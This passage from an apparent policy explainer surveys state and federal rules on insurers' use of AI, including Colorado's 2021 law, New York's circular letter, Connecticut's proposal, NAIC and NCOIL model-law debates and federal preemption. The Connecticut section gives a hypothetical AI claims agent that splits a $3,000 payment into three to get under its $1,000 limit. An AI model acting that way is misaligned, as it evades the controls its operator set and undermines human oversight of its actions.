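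### States that require more than answers

Most states that have issued the Model Bulletin rely on laws like these. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation cites the state's insurance trade practices statute as part of its authority, and Wisconsin OCI cites a claims settlement rule and its law on unfair marketing. Regulators in such states can ask how an insurer tests its models, but they generally need evidence that the company broke one of the older laws to penalize it. A few states have gone further or propose to.

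| Rule | Who is covered | What the insurer has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's insurance law and regulation | Life, private car and health insurers, under the current regulation | Govern its use of outside consumer data and models, document tests for unfair discrimination, report every year | Law passed in 2021; current regulation in force since October 15, 2025 |
| New York's circular letter | Insurers authorized in the state, and health plans | Test underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination before use and regularly afterwards | Issued July 11, 2024 |
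| Connecticut's bulletin | Certification covers domestic insurers | File an annual certification on AI | Issued February 26, 2024 |
| Connecticut's new proposal | Insurers that use AI in underwriting and claims | Test continually and be able to halt unauthorized actions | Reported December 4, 2026; a proposal |
| California's solvency regulation | Insurers, with more duties above $50 million in premiums | Assess how AI and other risks could affect long-term finances | Finalized by November 2, 2026 |

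### Colorado

Colorado is the only one of these states with a statute specifically about discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, covers "external consumer data and information sources," meaning data such as credit scores, social media habits, purchases, education and location that an insurer uses to supplement traditional information. It also covers algorithms and predictive models that use such data. The law applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and decisions about medical treatment, but exempts title insurance and most commercial policies.

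The definition of unfair discrimination requires the data or model to correlate with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and to produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. That outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," which includes losses and costs.

To illustrate the second part, suppose an insurer's pricing model uses shopping data, and as a result one racial group pays 12% more on average. If the group's claims also cost 12% more, the insurer has a good defense. If they cost only 5% more, the insurer has charged the group more than the difference in claims can explain, and it may have broken the law even though it never collected data on race.

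This definition would help with the Millbrook finding, which was hard to call discrimination under an ordinary claims law. In Colorado, the department could argue that the vendor's location data led to lower payments in mainly Black neighborhoods and that actual repair costs there did not justify the difference. Millbrook might reply that a table of local labor rates is not the kind of consumer data the legislature had in mind. That argument would be reasonable, but it would concern what counts as external data, and the company's intentions would not settle it.

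Colorado's statute leaves the details to the insurance commissioner, who writes rules for one type of insurance at a time. A governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023. In early 2024, JD Supra expected the state to add rules requiring insurers to test their use of external data. In October 2025, Colorado extended the governance regulation to private car and health insurers.

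Under Colorado's regulation, an insurer that uses external data must have a risk management framework overseen by its board and an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models. It must also document its tests for unfair discrimination, including the method, the results and what it did about them, and send the state an annual report signed by an officer. The inventory and testing records overlap with Exhibits A and C, but in Colorado an insurer that lacks them is violating the regulation even if no one has found a customer who was treated unfairly.

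The regulation does not prescribe one statistical test for every insurer, though Colorado's Division of Insurance proposed one for life insurers in a September 2023 draft. Insurers do not usually know their applicants' race, so they would have estimated it from names and addresses, then compared approval rates across groups. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have led to further tests to find the variables responsible. The estimates can be wrong about individuals and still be useful for comparing large groups, but a small insurer might have too few applicants for a useful comparison.

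Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, the law Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik described in June, is a general AI act under which a trained person must be able to override automated decisions. According to NAIC minutes, she said the person doing this "meaningful human review" must be trained in how the particular technology works, so an adjuster who knows cars well but not how the photo estimator reaches its figures would not qualify.

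Insurers need to check how the act applies to them alongside the 2021 insurance law. Colorado's earlier general AI act, from 2024, treated an insurer as compliant if it was subject to the insurance law and its rules. If the new act has an equally broad exemption, an insurer would have no separate duty under it to name a reviewer. Without that exemption, the insurer would have to follow two sets of rules, and an agency other than the insurance department might enforce the second.

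### New York

New York issued a circular letter, in which the Department of Financial Services explains how it interprets existing law. The department published a proposed version in January 2024. According to Bailey's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, the department expected insurers to govern their AI and external data and to test models for fairness before using them, though insurers were not required to do such testing at the time. The department issued the final version, Circular Letter No. 7, on July 11, 2024. In May 2026, New York was still on the NAIC's list of states with their own insurance rules or guidance on AI.

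The letter covers underwriting and pricing, so Millbrook's claims models fall outside it. For the models it does cover, an insurer should work through three steps:

1. Check whether the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similar customers.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference.
3. If there is such a reason, search for another variable or method that would serve the same purpose with less effect on the group.

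The department suggests the adverse impact ratio as one measure. If a home insurer accepts 90% of applicants in one group and 72% in another, the ratio is 72 ÷ 90, or 0.80. The department does not set a minimum ratio for all insurers, so the insurer must decide whether 0.80 needs an explanation and be able to defend that decision.

The third step makes New York's approach more demanding than a request to describe testing. Even if an insurer showed that its roof score predicts claims, it could still have more to do if a score based only on the roof's age would predict them almost as well and reject fewer people in the affected group. The insurer should repeat the assessment regularly and whenever it makes a material change, and keep the records ready for the department.

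A circular letter is weaker than Colorado's statute and regulation because it creates no new offense. If an insurer skipped the tests, New York would have to rely on the laws against unfair discrimination that the letter interprets. But the department would know which records to request, and an insurer without them would struggle to defend its prices.

Fred Karlinsky of Greenberg Traurig told the NAIC group in June that bias testing with annual attestations, as in Colorado and New York, was an emerging best practice. A company that sells in many states can find it simpler to test every model to the strictest state's standard than to keep a separate version for each state.

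### Connecticut

When Connecticut issued the NAIC's bulletin, it added a requirement that domestic insurers complete an AI certification by September 1, 2024, and every year after that. The NAIC's text requires no such certification (Day Pitney, 2024). An insurer can certify that it complies with the law through practices other than those in the bulletin, but it must describe them.

Connecticut requires insurers based in the state to file an annual AI certification, so someone at each company has to consider the subject every year. Without that requirement, an insurer may hear nothing about AI until an examiner writes to it. The department can later compare the certification with what an examiner finds, but the certification doesn't include test results.

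The new proposal, which Rodriguez reported on December 4, 2026, would go further by requiring ongoing tests and a way to halt unauthorized actions. The ability to halt them matters most for AI agents. For example, Millbrook might limit an AI claims agent to payments of $1,000. If the agent split a $3,000 payment into three, Millbrook would need a way to detect that and stop the agent before it paid hundreds of claims the same way.

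The proposal's effect will depend on its wording and the legal form Connecticut gives it. If the state adopts it as a statute or regulation, failing to test would itself be a violation, as it can be in Colorado. If the state issues another bulletin instead, testing would be closer to an expectation, and insurers might again be able to comply by other means. "Ongoing" could mean nightly or yearly testing, and an insurer could satisfy a loosely worded rule by checking for accuracy but not discrimination.

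### California

California's new solvency rule will require insurers to assess how AI, climate change, cyberattacks and other risks could affect their finances over the coming decades, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Insurers will have to consider their operations, investments and underwriting, and tell the state's insurance department how they are preparing. Companies with more than $50 million in direct annual premiums nationwide face additional requirements.

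An insurer could meet these duties without testing any model for unfair discrimination. It might examine how its premiums would change if self-driving cars greatly reduced accidents, or how its claims costs would change if criminals used AI to fake photographs of damage. A financial examiner could compare that analysis with the insurer's answers in Exhibit B about AI and its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment. If the insurer told California that a failure at one AI vendor could halt its claims payments for a month, but left that vendor's models out of the financial columns in Exhibit A, the examiner would have good reason to ask why.

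## Why regulators chose an examination tool before a new law

NAIC regulators discussed a model law on AI through much of 2025, but went ahead with the questionnaire for examiners. A model law might have required insurers to have an AIS Program, with penalties for those that lacked one, in every state whose legislature passed it.

Model laws take a long time to pass. The NAIC's Executive Committee has to approve a formal request before drafting starts, as it did in December 2025 for changes to the holding company act, according to Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Fall 2025 Meeting Summary*. Legislatures can then take years to pass the text. An NAIC report on state adoption shows no state action on changes the NAIC made in 2023 to its mortgage guaranty model. It also shows that 28 jurisdictions have passed the data security model law, which dates from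 2017. The Model Bulletin doesn't need a vote by a legislature, and almost as many jurisdictions adopted it in under two and a half years.

### What the NAIC asked in 2025

In May 2025 the AI working group published the NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025), with eight questions about a possible model law and two about an examination tool. The law would have had three "pillars": governance, transparency and accountability. The group asked whether existing laws already protected consumers well enough, whether one law should cover every type of insurance, whether small insurers should have lighter duties, and whether vendors needed a law of their own.

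The NAIC received 33 written responses, and speakers from 15 organizations commented at a meeting in Minneapolis on August 12.

Insurers' trade groups almost uniformly opposed a new law. According to NAIC minutes, Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC compared AI to a calculator or a spreadsheet, a tool that insurers use in activities the law already governs. Matt Vece of APCIA pointed out that regulators can already punish violations with penalties up to the loss of a license. Randi Chapman of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wanted regulators to identify a gap in current law before trying to fill it.

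Consumer and patient groups thought the gap was obvious. Peter Kochenburger of the Southern University Law Center proposed a fourth pillar, consumer protection, which would include a right to know what data an insurer uses and to correct errors. Doctors and hospitals were most worried about prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides before treatment whether to approve it. Michael Francisco of the Association for Clinical Oncology cited reports of algorithms that denied hundreds of thousands of claims after an average of 1.2 seconds each. The American Hospital Association wanted a qualified clinician to review every recommendation to deny care.

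Chapman replied that Blue Cross companies had already committed to this for denials on clinical grounds. When Robert Carey of Maine asked about other denials, such as for services the policy does not cover, Chapman had to check. The exchange shows why patient groups want a law, since a company can set the limits of its own commitment and later withdraw it.

Regulators disagreed about whether to pursue a model law. New Hampshire's department thought it had enough authority and recommended waiting. Dan Bumpus of Virginia called a model law premature and said experience with the examination tool should inform any future law. Jason Lapham of Colorado wanted to keep discussing a law, including one that would require insurers to measure their models' outcomes.

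On September 29, 2025, the group's chair, Michael Humphreys, asked members whether to pursue a model law or wait for feedback from the pilot, according to the NAIC (2025). He also raised two narrower options, a law limited to disclosure and one limited to health insurance. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, reported that Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, warned that other state or federal bodies would step in if insurance regulators did not act. Doug Ommen of Iowa replied that legal action might be needed, but that regulators first had to understand what insurers were doing. Kochenburger objected that people could always call work on AI premature, because the technology keeps changing.

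Regulators started with the questionnaire largely because they could do so without settling this argument. The answers could help supporters make the case for a law and help those who doubted the need for one look for gaps. Several opponents of a law had also urged the group to work on the tool or the Model Bulletin instead, though trade groups later objected to the pilot too.

Regulators have not revived the model law, but they have not ruled it out. *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the NAIC still had no AI model law and that Conway was still urging one. Conway's main evidence was Colorado's new general AI act, which gives the state's attorney general broad authority over AI but leaves out insurers because the 2021 insurance law already covers them. Conway said insurers had resisted the 2021 law but were "exceptionally happy" to have it when the alternative was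 a second regulator.

### The legislators' draft

State legislators have an association of their own, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which also writes model laws. Its draft on AI is narrower than the NAIC's idea and much stricter. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about claims. Only a "qualified human professional," meaning someone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim, could deny all or part of it. That person would have to:

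- analyze the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm
- check the accuracy of the algorithm's output
- review any earlier decision on the claim by another employee

The insurer would record who decided, when and why. Its denial letter would give the claimant a contact and confirm that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The insurer would also describe its use of AI in its claims manual, and the commissioner could examine whether it complied.

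These duties would change how Millbrook Auto, the fictional insurer, handles repairs. Suppose its software estimates $2,000 for a repair and the policyholder's garage charges $2,600. If paying $2,000 counts as denying part of the claim, which the draft leaves unclear, an adjuster would have to assess the damage without relying on the software. Millbrook's ten adjusters each approve about 24 estimates a day. Spending 20 minutes on an independent review of each would fill their eight-hour day, so Millbrook would probably have to rehire some of the people it let go.

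The draft also covers ordinary algorithms, defined as mathematical processes that follow set rules, so a person would have to handle even a claim that a fixed rule rejects as a duplicate. J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council (AITC) raised this problem at a meeting on November 14, 2025, according to NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee* (2026). He said that software already settles more than 90% of claims in many parts of health insurance, and that human review of simple denials would add cost without much benefit. A reviewer might also just confirm whatever the AI recommended. Requiring independent analysis, as the draft does, is a reasonable way to address this, but it is also the most expensive part of the draft.

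Wieske offered an alternative that would put the Model Bulletin's approach into law. Insurers would have to govern and test their AI across the whole business and disclose where they use it, and regulators could check. AITC (2025) describes the approach as based on certification. The proposal was a change of position for the AITC, which had told the NAIC in August that an AI model law was premature. Wieske said an interim step made sense because states were likely to introduce bad AI laws.

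The alternative would also cover cases that NCOIL's draft, which is limited to claims, would miss. Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana described one such case, in which an insurance agent's quote for a home stopped halfway through and the underwriter's only explanation was "AI and other factors."

Other trade groups opposed any model law. Their *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025) quoted NCOIL's own comment to the NAIC that legislation might struggle to keep pace with AI. NCOIL made that comment on June 30, 2025, less than two weeks after the date on its draft model law.

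The committee did not vote on either text in November 2025. In April 2026 it instead adopted a resolution from Assemblyman Erik Dilan of New York, who also sponsored the draft model. NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) encourages states to protect consumers, possibly through legislation, but places no duties on insurers. Members heard presentations on AI at the July meeting, and NCOIL (2026) reported no action on the model. Whether legislators took it up at their annual meeting on November 19–22 is unconfirmed, so it is safest to treat it as unadopted.

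### Why federal law usually gives way on insurance

The resolution was mainly a response to the federal government. Federal law normally preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, however, a federal law does not preempt a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" unless the federal law "specifically relates to the business of insurance."

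If Congress barred states from regulating automated decisions without mentioning insurance, Colorado could argue that its insurance law would still apply, because the ban would impair a state law written to regulate insurers. Colorado would lose that argument if Congress added the words "including decisions by insurers."

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department is to list "onerous" laws and limit some broadband grants for states that have them. Two other agencies are to consider federal standards that might override state law, and officials are to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

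The December 2025 executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Sullivan & Cromwell's July 2026 presentation to legislators, *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), explains that preemption must come from Congress. Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*, expected little effect on state rules aimed only at insurers' AI. Birrane, who led the committee behind the Model Bulletin, knows the state system well but is not a detached observer of it.

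The NAIC was more alarmed. In its *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), it asked the administration to reconsider the order or at least affirm state regulation of insurers' AI. It warned that the order could affect routine analytical tools "even when no true AI is involved." Yet the NAIC itself counts GLMs as AI, and a federal law with an equally broad definition could reach them too.

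Federal action in 2026 was slower than the order suggested. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by April, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). By mid-July the Justice Department's task force was operating, but the Commerce Department had not published its list, which was due within 90 days of the order. Sullivan & Cromwell thought Congress had little interest in broad preemption.

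In November, officials from the White House's AI task force recommended that federal agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure about AI (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The Supplement also depends on companies disclosing problems, but it does not ease their liability.

### Is a questionnaire harder to preempt?

The Model Bulletin may have some protection from a federal ban on state AI regulation because states base it on laws that do not mention AI. Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes* suggests that insurance regulators could argue that such guidance falls outside a ban. The same reasoning applies to the Supplement, since examiners send it under their general power to examine insurers.

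The table compares it with a state statute on insurers' AI. Only the first row is straightforward; the others involve some prediction.

| Federal action | State AI statute for insurers | The Supplement, under a general examination law |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order alone | Stays in force | Stays in use |
| A general AI law that does not mention insurance | Probably survives under McCarran-Ferguson | Probably survives for the same reason |
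| A law that expressly bars state AI rules for insurers | Overridden | Might survive if the ban covers only AI-specific laws |
| A lawsuit under the Equal Protection Clause | Exposed if it requires insurers to prevent unequal outcomes | Less exposed, because it asks about tests without requiring a result |

The last row matters because McCarran-Ferguson limits acts of Congress, not the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that the act removed Commerce Clause limits on state insurance regulation, which rules out one common challenge to a state law, but the guarantee of equal protection still applies.

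The federal government has already used that guarantee against a state AI law, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI to block Colorado's 2024 general AI act. The government argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race, sex and religion when they build models. Colorado has since revised the act, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns that insurance rules with similar duties could face similar suits. Colorado's 2021 insurance law is an obvious candidate for such a suit, though it allows differences that losses and costs can explain.

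The Supplement has its own weakness because it consists almost entirely of requests for information. According to Foley's *NAIC Issues Statement Regarding AI Executive Order*, the order also targets state laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A First Amendment challenge looks weak because insurers would answer examiners confidentially rather than make public statements, and they have answered examiners' questions for generations. But a federal ban could expressly cover state inquiries about AI, whatever regulators call them.

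The vendor framework may be more open to legal challenge than either. McCarran-Ferguson protects state laws that regulate the business of insurance, and a company that sells roof scores is not an insurer. A state could sensibly argue that it regulates the score only because insurers use it to set prices, but a court might not accept that argument for every rule about vendors.

Preemption is therefore a reason to keep the questionnaire, but only a modest reason to prefer it to a statute. Both are equally safe from the executive order, and a statute could avoid the main constitutional risk by regulating governance without requiring equal outcomes.

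### What each route can do

Speed is the best argument for the questionnaire. The pilot started within months of the first draft, and staff could add a definition of agentic AI without asking fifty legislatures to amend their laws. The questionnaire also lets a regulator learn about a model before deciding what rule, if any, should apply to it.

Policyholders gain very little directly from the Supplement. If Millbrook underpays for a repair, the Supplement does not give the owner an explanation, a contact or the right to correct a wrong photograph. NCOIL's draft would provide a contact and a decision made by a person, and Kochenburger's proposal would add access to the data. A law can also require an insurer to test its models. The consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum complained to Hilton that the Model Bulletin's main message to insurers was "obey the law," and adding a list of questions about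 the bulletin does not change that message.

Federal rules could spare an insurer from following different AI requirements in every state where it sells policies. Recamara (2025) reports in *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* that the administration argues a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder. That is true, but even under a single AI rule, Millbrook would still have to settle each claim under the law of the state concerned. Because the administration wants a "minimally burdensome" standard, much of the uniformity might come from removing state duties without replacing them.

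Starting with the questionnaire was sensible as long as regulators use it to decide whether they need a law. The pilot states could list every harmful practice they found and note whether an existing law let them stop it. Any practice that hurt policyholders and that no law covered would be the kind of gap Chapman asked regulators to identify. The NAIC has not set a date for deciding whether a law is needed, which leaves Kochenburger's objection unanswered.
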